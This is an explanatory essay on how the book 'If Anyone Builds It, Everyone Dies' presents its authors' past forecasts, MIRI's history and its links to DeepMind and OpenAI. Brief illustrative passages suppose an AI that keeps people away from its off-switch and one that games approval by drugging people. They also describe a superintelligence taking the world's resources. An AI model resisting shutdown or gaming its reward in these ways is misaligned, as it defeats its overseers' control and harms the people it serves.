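# How "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" presents its authors' past predictions

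## The book, its authors and how their account can be checked

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that if anyone used methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than humans, it would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and both had written about the subject long before 2025, Yudkowsky for more than twenty years. In that time they took positions on when powerful AI would arrive, what technology would produce it, how fast it would outgrow human ability, which research could make it safe and how hard that would be. Events have since tested some of those positions. The book and its companion website describe this history, partly explicitly and partly by implication.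 The older writings are public, so readers can check the account against them.

### The book and its readers

Little, Brown and Company published Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the United States on 16 September 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The Bodley Head published the British edition two days later, with the subtitle *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The book is short, at about 60,000 words according to *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares's announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong.

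Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an introduction on what people can and cannot foresee, then present their case in three parts. "Nonhuman Minds" contains the main argument, in six chapters. "One Extinction Scenario" is a story about how things might go. "Facing the Challenge" covers why the problem is so hard to solve and what to do about it, and includes a chapter titled "Shut It Down".

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the argument starts from the fact that companies train AI systems without understanding how those systems work inside. Training favours success, and a system that succeeds at hard tasks will act, with great persistence, as if it wanted to succeed. It will end up pursuing goals that only loosely match what its makers rewarded. The authors compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked the taste of sugar because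 sugar provided energy. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. A system much more capable than humans would use the world's resources for its own ends, and humans would lose any contest over them.

MIRI (2025), in an appeal for donations, quotes the central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if anyone builds such an AI using anything remotely like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The authors add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. But Steven Adler points out in his review of the book that they name no date, do not claim to know whether the technology behind today's chatbots will be enough, and do not commit to any particular sequence of steps by which an AI would defeat humanity. The book calls these "hard calls" and only the fatal outcome an "easy call".

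Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky wanted to bring the conversation about AI risk into the mainstream, and in the book they write of rallying decision-makers and ordinary people. Scott Alexander (2025) writes in *Book Review* that MIRI is betting that the public is tired of careful messaging and might rise up against AI if someone made the case without hedging. Soares told LessWrong regulars that the content would not shock them, but someone who picks the book up in an airport has read none of the earlier material and has to take the authors' description of it on trust.

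Many such people did buy it, though bestseller rankings give only a rough idea of how many. The book reached seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Before publication, Soares had relayed the publisher's estimate that 10,000 advance orders would give it a good chance of making the list. MIRI reported at the end of 2025 that it had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it had earned from it.

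Each chapter ends with a code that readers can scan for further material on the website. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the supplement to the introduction, that these pages answer common questions and cover background that was not essential to the book, which can stand without them. MIRI credits its communications team with assembling them. Something missing from the book may therefore be covered in the supplement, but only readers who look for it there will see it. MIRI staff have also discussed the past in forum threads, where they may speak only for themselves. One employee who defended old projects in the comments under the 2025 appeal said the defence was an employee's opinion and not MIRI's position. An admission in a forum comment therefore shouldn't be counted as one made in the book.

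### The authors and their institute

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, its goal at first was to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, and LessWrong grew out of them. MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* records that he also contributed chapters to two academic anthologies. He has therefore published a large body of writing with known dates, some of it written quickly for a blog and some of it for editors.

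Soares joined MIRI later, after working as a software engineer at Google and Microsoft. MIRI's *Our Team* names him as the main author of most of the institute's technical research agenda, including a 2014 overview and the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". He took over running the institute in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and is now its president.

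The difference in their careers is easy to miss. According to the American publisher's description of the book, both men have studied the subject "for decades", while the biography of Soares on the same page puts his time at "over a decade". A forecast from 2001 or 2008 is Yudkowsky's alone. Soares is responsible for it only to the extent that he now endorses it or puts his name to a description of it.

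The institute announced its change to its present name on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). It gave up the old name because it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University the month before, and the two organisations had agreed that one of them should stop using the word "Singularity". At about the same time, the institute handed off its work on teaching rationality and turned to research. Anyone looking for its earlier statements has to search under the old name or the initials SIAI.

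### The terms of the dispute

*Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares using "superintelligence" for an AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". The chess program Stockfish does not qualify, because it beats every human at chess but does nothing else. A superintelligence would also have to outdo the best chemists, programmers and negotiators at their own work.

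Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. This could fail if a company that wants a helpful assistant trains a system by rewarding it when people express approval. Given enough power, the system might find that it can get more approving words by drugging people than by helping them.

The authors' earlier writings often discuss two ways of building AI. In symbolic AI, people write the rules. A symbolic junk mail filter might contain the line "if the message mentions a lottery and the sender is unknown, block it", and a programmer can find that line to learn why a message was blocked. A neural network filter starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights, which together turn a message into a verdict. An automatic procedure feeds it one message after another, each time adjusting every weight to make the right verdict more likely. The filter eventually works,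 but it contains no readable rule about lotteries. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and it produced today's leading AI systems. The book's phrase "grown, not crafted" refers to this process.

In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts anywhere from hours to months. For example, a laboratory might have a system as good as an ordinary engineer in January and one better than all human engineers by March. If the same progress took until the end of the decade, the takeoff would be slow. Timelines and takeoff speeds are separate, so a person can expect, without contradiction, that AI will arrive late and then take off fast. One way takeoff could be fast is through an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM", in which an AI designs a better AI,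 which designs a better one still, with each round quicker or larger than the last.

Agent foundations is MIRI's name for its mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning and acting system would work and could be made safe. For example, a machine that gets credit only for finishing a task gets none if someone switches it off before it finishes, so a capable enough machine has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Researchers in agent foundations try to define precisely a goal that removes this reason without giving the machine a new reason to switch itself off.

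### Four ways to treat an earlier view

An author can say that a past opinion proved right, admit that it was a mistake, call it irrelevant to the present argument, or leave it out. An invented example shows how differently these choices affect a reader.

In 2005 a hydrologist publishes an article saying that the concrete in the dam above a town is cracking and that the dam will fail by 2015. Twenty years later the dam still stands and the concrete has turned out to be sound, but water is seeping under the foundations. She writes a book to warn the town that the dam will fail.

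She might say that she has been warning about this dam for twenty years and that the seepage proves her right. A reader who finds the old article will see that she was right about the danger but wrong about the cause and the date. Her claim therefore gives her more authority than the article supports.

She might instead write that she was wrong to blame the concrete and wrong to say 2015. Readers may then reasonably discount the next date she gives them. But if she also says what changed her mind, such as a survey of the concrete in 2012, they learn how she responds to evidence, which is worth knowing before they take her advice.

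Or she might say that her old opinions do not matter and that people should look at the seepage measurements. This can be a good reply, because her past mistake about concrete does not make measurements less reliable if an independent engineer can repeat them. The reply is weaker if the measurements are ambiguous and the case rests on her judgement of what they mean, since the 2005 article is evidence about that judgement. Whether an old view is relevant therefore depends on whether the new argument relies on giving the author's judgement special weight.

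Finally, she might not mention the article. Her readers will then suppose either that she is new to the dam or that she always worried about the foundations. This may be innocent, since a short book has to leave out nearly everything and an abandoned opinion about concrete may not deserve a page. The omission is more serious if the book also cites her long experience as a reason to believe her. The promotion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar appeal to experience. Besides the publisher's "decades", the publisher's page carries an endorsement from the philosopher Huw Price, who commends the authors for having written about these risks since before the AI industry existed in its present form.

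An old statement can also need more than one label. The hydrologist was right about the danger but wrong about the deadline, and a fair account would treat the two separately.

### Judging old forecasts

People can give a wrong account of their past predictions without being dishonest. Once they know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was and to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The hydrologist may sincerely recall having doubted the foundations all along. Her critics can make the same error when they judge what she wrote. Now that neural networks have succeeded, for example, an old text that doubts them looks more foolish than it may have looked to informed people when it appeared. The best protection is to read the old text, with its date, alongside what others in the field believed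 at the time.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the authors' supplement to the book, explains how to grade forecasts given as probabilities. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the true outcome rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes something is 80% likely would expect to score 0.8 on average by claiming to be certain, but only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting 80%. (MIRI's page has 0.64, which leaves out the second product.) The supplement instead uses the logarithm of the probability, so that claiming certainty and being wrong scores minus infinity, and reporting one's actual belief gives the best average score.

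Under this rule, one forecaster's lead over another is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose one person gave an event a probability of 90%, the rest of the field gave it 10%, and the event happened. Her lead would be the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If the field had said 85%, her lead would have been under 0.06. A correct forecast therefore counts for more when others disagreed. With the field at 10%, she would have trailed by the same 2.2 if the event had not happened.

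Vague forecasts earn little credit for a related reason. Almost any future fits the statement that AI will matter a great deal in the coming decades, so everyone can give it a probability of nearly 100% and no forecaster scores better than another. The date of writing shows that a forecast came before the event, and a deadline makes it possible for the forecast to fail. The hydrologist's "by 2015" was wrong, but the deadline let readers see that, which they couldn't have done if she had said "one day".

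Old essays rarely include percentages, so a reader has to estimate roughly how confident the writer was and how many informed people disagreed. The book's main claim can't be scored even roughly, because it has no deadline, it concerns a machine that nobody has built yet, and if it is correct, nobody will be alive to score it. Only the forecasts that Yudkowsky and Soares made along the way can be scored now.

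## What the book and its supplement say about MIRI's history

Most readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will learn about MIRI's past from a few pages in the introduction. There Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the institute began, what research it did, which of its effects they regret, and why they stopped expecting researchers to make superintelligence safe in time. Other records cover much of this, including meetings, documents and changes of plan. The book's account mostly agrees with those records but condenses them, and the authors and MIRI tell parts of the story differently online.

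### Building superintelligence, then building it safely

Yudkowsky and Soares call MIRI "the first organized group" to say that superintelligent AI was predictably coming, that it might be technically hard to make it help humanity, and that someone should start work straight away. Collier finds the book incoherent in the review *More Was Possible*, but calls Yudkowsky "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety.

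MIRI did not start out with this message. When it opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence, which he and Soares now want banned. They write in the printed book that he set out to build one in 2000, had begun to suspect by 2001 that it might not reliably act in humanity's interests, and understood by 2003 how hard alignment was. Readers can learn this history without visiting the website.

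Documents from the period fit these dates. Timelines Wiki lists a first version of Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17, a design for a superhuman AI in 1998, and "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000. In these writings, the Singularity is the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. He seems to have assumed that a mind intelligent enough to understand morality would also follow it. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to see that it might not, just as a burglar can fully understand that a householder wants to keep her jewellery and still take it. He released a first version of "Creating Friendly AI", about designing a benevolent machine, in April 2001, nine months after the founding.

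Yudkowsky continued the project after giving up the assumption. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language intended to help build a superhuman AI, and canceled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". Until 2006, the institute listed its main purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". As late as 2015, its stated purpose still allowed for building a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals" if necessary.

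Charities may be slow to revise such wording, so the forms could have lagged behind what the staff intended. But MIRI also funded work on building AI. In 2008 it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. MIRI's director of research, Ben Goertzel, ran its part of the work, and eleven interns joined the project that summer. MIRI later gave OpenCog less priority, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

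The date 2003 in the book could therefore mislead readers. Yudkowsky concluded that year that building a safe superintelligence would be much harder than he had thought, but he did not turn against superintelligence then. MIRI's demand that nobody build one came about twenty years later.

### Two decades of research

Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI conducted technical research for two decades. The best-documented part is its work on agent foundations and the related workshops. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012 and three more by the following September. In April 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics.

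That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, who had published a long critique of MIRI the year before. The record of the conversation from Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, lists research workshops first among MIRI's tactics. Yudkowsky said his own next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

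Thirteen years after MIRI's founding, Yudkowsky was still writing down the problems he wanted other researchers to solve. MIRI dates its work on foundational mathematics to 2013–2018. Before that, it ran an annual conference and Yudkowsky wrote essays on human reasoning, partly in the hope of attracting people able to do the technical work. He published on AI throughout, so "two decades" is a fair description of his own career, though a generous one for the institute as a whole.

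MIRI made a stronger claim in its 2025 appeal to donors, saying that its main focus "from 2000 to ~2022" had been technical research into building such AIs without catastrophe. That starting date counts the institute's first year as safety research, although its goal that year was to bring smarter-than-human AI sooner. The book gives a franker account than the appeal, including the original goal and the dates on which Yudkowsky began to doubt it.

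### DeepMind's first major funder

Yudkowsky and Soares then name two effects of MIRI's work that they regard "with ambivalence or regret". The first is that "we" introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to their first major funder at a conference MIRI organised. Hassabis and Legg were founders of DeepMind, the London company that is now Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

According to a profile of Yudkowsky in DT Next, the funder was the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, and Yudkowsky personally made the introduction in 2010. MIRI's conference that year, the Singularity Summit, met in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August, so the introduction presumably happened there. "We" has to mean the institute, since Soares did not join MIRI until 2014, by Collier's account.

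According to Timelines Wiki, Thiel had matched donations to MIRI up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisors in February 2006. He and later his foundation remained important funders until 2015. MIRI thus introduced a company that was trying to build advanced AI to a funder of its own work on making such AI safe. In the same year, MIRI rewrote its charitable purpose to include improving the chances of "humanity surviving future technological advances".

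It is harder to say how much the introduction changed. The reviewer for Transformer, a publication about AI, argues in *Book Review* that Thiel's investment helped launch the race that Yudkowsky had spent years warning against. An early backer matters most when other investors are unwilling, and in 2010 few would have taken a plan to build general AI seriously. But Hassabis and Legg already had the plan, and they might have found the money elsewhere a year or two later. In that case, MIRI made DeepMind's work happen earlier but is not the reason it exists. Anyone who thinks, as the authors do, that the world needs more time would still consider that harmful.

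"Ambivalence" is also a defensible word here. Legg was a longtime follower of Yudkowsky, according to the same review. If someone was going to build such a company, a founder who had at least heard the case for danger may have been better than one who had not. Nobody can observe whether this made DeepMind more careful than another company in its place would have been.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

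The second effect is the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Sam Altman, its chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many of his colleagues interested in AGI, and with a "critical" part in the decision to found the company. They write that Altman "once claimed" this and do not say whether he was right.

Altman has put it more strongly elsewhere. The Transformer reviewer quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and DT Next reports that he suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky believes that accelerating AGI will kill everyone, so these remarks are hard to read as simple compliments. Altman also has something to gain from presenting his company's best-known opponent as one of its inspirations. For both reasons, the authors' caution about his claim is reasonable.

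Some independent evidence supports this. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, was an avid reader of Yudkowsky when young, according to *Book Review*. Elon Musk, who also helped start the company, has cited Yudkowsky's ideas. But neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have taken part in planning OpenAI. In 2015, some months before the launch, Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss starting an AI research organisation. The guests on record include Musk, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, but no one from MIRI.

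MIRI could have declined to introduce Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, but to avoid influencing Altman and Brockman, Yudkowsky would have had to leave his warnings unpublished or find a way to write them that did not make AGI sound like the most important thing anyone could work on. The two cases are probably connected. People who followed OpenAI's founding often cite Musk's fear of what Hassabis might do with AGI as one of the motives for it. If they are right, MIRI's help to DeepMind contributed indirectly to the creation of OpenAI.

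Anthropic, a third leading developer, has a looser connection. The Transformer reviewer describes Amodei, who co-founded it after working at OpenAI, as an early adherent of the rationalist and effective altruist movements that Yudkowsky's writing helped to create. According to Timelines Wiki, Amodei also joined the first call in a 2011 correspondence about MIRI's work between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's donors.

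Writers with no sympathy for Yudkowsky describe his influence in similar terms. In a mocking *New Statesman* article, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) calls him one of the key figures who gave the AI industry its intellectual basis, and adds that he has since changed his mind dramatically. Nobody seems to accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of inventing these connections to make MIRI look important.

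### The warnings that founders had to dismiss

After stating the two regrets, the authors write that, years before any of today's AI companies existed, MIRI's warnings were "the ones you needed to dismiss" if you wanted to build genuinely smart AI.

The order of events is right, at least for the companies that set out to build AGI. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger by 2001, while DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. There is also evidence that the warnings had reached some AI researchers by December 2009, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. It was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. But a textbook citation does not show that researchers felt they had to answer him before continuing their work. Most were working on narrower problems and could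 ignore the question. The claim is more believable if it refers to the few people then trying to build general AI, such as Hassabis and Legg.

Even for them, "dismiss" is not quite the right word. Yudkowsky argued that machines could become far more capable than people and that this would matter more than anything else. He also argued that such machines would be deadly unless someone first solved a very hard problem. An ambitious reader could accept the first argument and reject the second, or accept both and decide that he had better build such machines before someone less careful did. In his tribute, Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting him interested, which sounds more like accepting half of the message than dismissing it.

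Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who recommends the book, describes this pattern in his review and judges it more harshly than the authors do. He would say that MIRI's efforts "backfired spectacularly", since they helped to fund DeepMind and inspire OpenAI. He suggests that people who heard superintelligence was extremely dangerous concluded that it must be exciting and valuable, and that they had to build it first to stop anyone else from monopolising or misusing it. He still agrees with most of the book's argument, and he treats the backfiring as a failure to prevent a disaster, which leaves open whether the danger is real.

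*Book Review* presents the same events as a tragedy. Yudkowsky tries to build AGI, sees the danger, and sets out to warn the world, but the people he most needs to deter find his warnings "intoxicating". The reviewer ends by comparing him with Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The comparison does not fit the rest of the story very well, because Cassandra's listeners did nothing with her prophecies, while Brockman and Altman, by the reviewer's own account, paid close attention to Yudkowsky and drew the wrong conclusion.

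In the comments under the review, a defender of the book objected to the complaints about style, asked which arguments the reviewer actually rejected, and pointed to the online supplement for topics that did not fit in the book's 233 pages. The commenter did not address DeepMind or OpenAI. There may have been little to dispute, since the authors had already expressed regret in print.

### "We've pivoted once"

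The book's website repeats the founding story in its answer to a question about bias, *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* Soares and Yudkowsky explain there that MIRI pays their salaries and depends on donations, which the book might increase. They say that the whole advance went on publicity and that the royalties go to MIRI to repay its costs. Their contract would give them a share of the profits only after MIRI had substantially recovered its investment, which they do not expect to happen. They write that they would be "ecstatic" to conclude that civilisation was not in danger.

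They then say they would not find it hard to change their minds if the evidence called for it, because they have done so before. MIRI began as a project to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky took a year to realize that the result might not be good, and about two more to realize how hard it would be to make it good. "We've pivoted once," they write, adding that they would be glad to do so again.

The supplement's dates match the book's, so the two accounts are factually consistent. The episode is some evidence of open-mindedness, because Yudkowsky gave up a belief on which he had founded an institute and begun to raise money, and people rarely do that lightly. But Soares, who arrived more than ten years later, had no part in the change. Yudkowsky also moved from confidence to alarm, and did so more than twenty years ago, so the episode is weak evidence of whether people whose salaries depend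 on raising an alarm could conclude that there was no need for one.

The "year" is also a favourable count, because it starts at the founding of the institute. Yudkowsky had been writing in favour of superintelligence since 1996, and his first doubts came more than four years after that. In 2008 he titled a blog post about his mistake "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", which is much harsher than anything on the incentives page.

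The word "once" also needs qualifying, because MIRI's own documents use "pivot" for several other changes of course. MIRI's history page dates the turn to alignment to between 2000 and 2003, and then describes a "major pivot" that began in 2020. MIRI (2024) announced, in a post on its communications strategy, that it had "pivoted" to put policy, communications and research on governance ahead of technical alignment research. The 2025 appeal also describes MIRI's turn to public warning as a pivot.

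The two uses can be reconciled. On the incentives page, a pivot seems to mean a reversal on whether superintelligence is dangerous, which has happened only once. The later pivots changed what MIRI did about a danger it already believed in, though some also followed from changes of belief. According to the history page, MIRI's leaders became more worried in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and by 2020 they doubted that their research would succeed in time. They have evidently revised their views more than once, each time becoming more pessimistic.

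### "Our efforts failed"

MIRI admits failure most plainly on the page of its website that introduces the institute: "Unfortunately, our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency." It adds that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved before companies build smarter-than-human AI.

The corresponding passage in the book is about more than MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe advances from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the reasoning models of 2024, and observe that safety research fell far behind. They conclude that humanity could not engineer its way to safety in time. A newcomer could read this as insiders' judgement on the whole field. According to the website's history page, progress was slow "both at MIRI and in the field as a whole", and MIRI's leadership lost confidence in the institute's existing lines of research. Mowshowitz, who knew that history when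 he read the book, took the authors to be admitting that their earlier efforts had often gone badly.

Failing to prevent an emergency is also different from helping to cause it. The history page covers twenty-five years and includes the conference series, the name change and the workshops, but it has no entry for the introduction to Thiel or the founding of OpenAI. Readers have to go to the printed book for those.

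## Timelines and the distinction between easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares tell MIRI's history in an introduction titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". They argue that people with the right knowledge can predict some things about the future, that nobody can predict others, and that a competent forecaster knows the difference. Their examples of easy calls include heavier-than-air flight, nuclear weapons and a crewed voyage to the Moon. People who understood the physics could predict long in advance that someone would eventually achieve these things, but they could not reliably predict when.

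An outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. For example, anyone can predict that an amateur will lose to the chess engine Stockfish, although nobody can predict the moves. Not knowing the moves doesn't make the result uncertain, because almost every possible game ends the same way. But people know this about Stockfish because they have watched it beat strong players many times. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show from theory that nearly all paths end in extinction.

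The book treats that ending as an easy call and its date and route as hard ones. Scott Alexander notes in *Book Review* that the extinction story in the middle of the book comes with a warning that it is only an example. Readers may still come away with a date. The reviewer for Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, writes that superintelligence could be a reality "within years, not decades", a phrase that seems to be the reviewer's own. MIRI's warning that companies will build superintelligence before anyone solves alignment concerns only the order of events, so it doesn't depend on the year.

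The distinction protects the book's central claim from errors about timing, as some invented figures show. The chance that superintelligence kills everyone by 2040 is the chance that someone builds it in time for that, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone once it exists. Suppose the second probability is 95%. If the chance of someone building it in time is 80%, the chance of extinction by 2040 is 76%. If the first probability is only 10%, the chance of extinction falls to 9.5%. A badly wrong date can therefore greatly change the danger by 2040 without changing the 95%, which is all that the book's title is about. A government deciding whether to stop AI development this year has to consider both probabilities. The authors can reply that if nobody knows the date, nobody can safely assume there is time to wait.

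### Forecasts from 1999 to 2001

Yudkowsky used to name years freely. The best-documented examples come from 1999 to 2001, when he was 19 to 21 and wrote about future technology on mailing lists and his own web pages. *Major Technologies* (1999) replies to someone who had asked for scenarios but expressly not for dates. It predicts a wave of new inventions, including ways of altering the brain that would set off religious riots, and ends with the years by which he expected either the singularity or extinction to have happened. In *The next 100 months* (1999), he imagined his future institute announcing an AI test in jargon that avoided the word "Singularity".

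*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) explained how to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes two more forecasts, one about the AI that the institute hoped to build and one about nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things atom by atom. Yudkowsky quoted another of his old forecasts in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

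| Written | Forecast | How he described it | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Singularity or extinction by 2025; 2005 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest | "It should all be over" | Neither by 2025; 2040 is still ahead | *Major Technologies* |
| 1999 | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | "My own guess" | It has not arrived | Garfinkel |
| 1999 | Seed AI surpasses humans in 2020; war with nanotechnology before 2015 | "Most realistic estimate" | Neither happened | *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* |
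| October 1999 | The institute announces an AI test in July 2007 | "Hoped-for timeline" | No such test | *The next 100 months* |
| January 2000 | Seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005 | "Target date" | Missed | *The Plan to Singularity* |
| 2001 | The institute's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | "Best guess" | It did not happen | Garfinkel |

Some of these were deadlines or targets rather than ordinary forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky described 2010 as the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies appeared, not as the most likely date. He wrote that people could not count on succeeding by 2005, or on having until 2020. In 2001 he again called 2005 a target, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of reaching it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Missing a target may mean he was too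 optimistic, but it does not necessarily mean he made a false prediction. Other figures were conditional. In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), he explained that a label he attached to some dates stood for "Current Rate No Singularity", which apparently meant the year something would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no superintelligence intervened.

The 2001 statement about the institute's AI was a real forecast, although he called it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. He later explained that his actual guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that a date outside the range no longer seemed very likely. Suppose he gave that range a probability of 80% and a sceptic gave it 10%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that the book's supplement recommends, the sceptic now leads by the logarithm of 0.9/0.2, or about 1.5.

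A mailing-list reply that appears to be his, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, is bolder. A correspondent worries about being too old to see the singularity and about still having a mortgage. The person replying warns that the range still extends to 2020, but describes 2025 as "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that the correspondent can rely on it.

Yudkowsky came closer to being right with one prediction in January 1999. He expected the next big technology to be collaborative filtering, software that recommends things to people based on what similar people chose, and he expected it to strain society. Recommendation systems did become central to the internet, and many people now blame them for political and social harm. He gave no year for the prediction, saying only that it would happen before the rest of the upheaval.

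### From naming dates to refusing them

Yudkowsky has disowned his early dates mostly through a general disclaimer. On his personal website, he tells visitors to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says that he does not share that person's opinions. The disclaimer covers every forecast in the table, but it doesn't specify which opinions were wrong, or why.

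*The Plan to Singularity* carries an older notice, dated by Timelines Wiki to September 2000, that much of it is obsolete. Yudkowsky did not use the notice to withdraw the dates he had predicted. He explained that the new institute had made parts of the plan unnecessary, and he had become more optimistic about building seed AI because he understood it better and thought he might need fewer resources than he had expected.

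By the middle of the 2010s he took a very different view. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan asks him how his expectations differ from those of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for dating the singularity from trends in computing. Yudkowsky answers that AI is a software problem, so nobody can time it with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He says that nobody has a graph of progress towards the threshold he cares about, where AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and that this threshold cannot be "known to be near, nor known to be far". He adds that ignorance justifies a wide range of dates, not confidence that AI is a long way off.

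His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* develops this into an argument for acting early. It begins with a psychology experiment from the 1960s, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Most students reported the smoke when they were alone, but few did when two people working for the experimenters sat in the room and ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only alerts people to a fire but also lets them leave without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such signal before AGI arrived, and argued that anyone who waited for one would wait too long.

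Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium very unlikely three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which leading AI researchers had said AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years, and they hesitated. He argued that if they could not confidently rule out feats two years ahead, they had little basis for ruling out AGI for decades.

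Wright and Fermi both expected their technologies to arrive later than they did, or never. Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 and 2001 were too early instead. They support his general point just as well, since they also show that people who think hard about a technology can badly misjudge its date. But they also show that the technology may arrive later than a worried person expects.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky addresses his mistaken 1999 forecast in an imaginary conversation. A critic says that the young man who made it must have a deep defect of character. "Eliezer" answers that almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts in 1999. He also credits the young man with being plainly wrong in a way he could notice, instead of protecting himself with a range of dates too wide to be disproved.

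This is a good defence of having named a year, but it fits badly with what Yudkowsky does now. In the same essay he calls naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and says that he has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because the numbers might be worse than the intuitions. If he names no year, nobody can show that his prediction was wrong, as readers can with his younger self. His refusal does not mean that he has no opinion. He published the fire-alarm essay in the year that MIRI's leaders grew more worried about an early arrival.

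### Whether the nanotechnology forecast was a failed date

The *Guardian*'s review of the book brings up Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. In the passage that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky guesses that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He then says that deliberate misuse would be a "virtual certainty" and that the technology would be powerful enough to destroy the planet. The forecast is usually shortened to a slightly different claim, that he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010.

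Yudkowsky reached the date by discounting a graph he recalled, which showed the smallest objects people could manipulate shrinking to the scale of atoms in about 2035. Researchers had already moved single atoms and made artificial ones, and he took this as a sign that nanotechnology was "just around the corner". He believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who had done most to popularise the idea, was then giving a date of about 2013, only a few years later than Yudkowsky's own guess.

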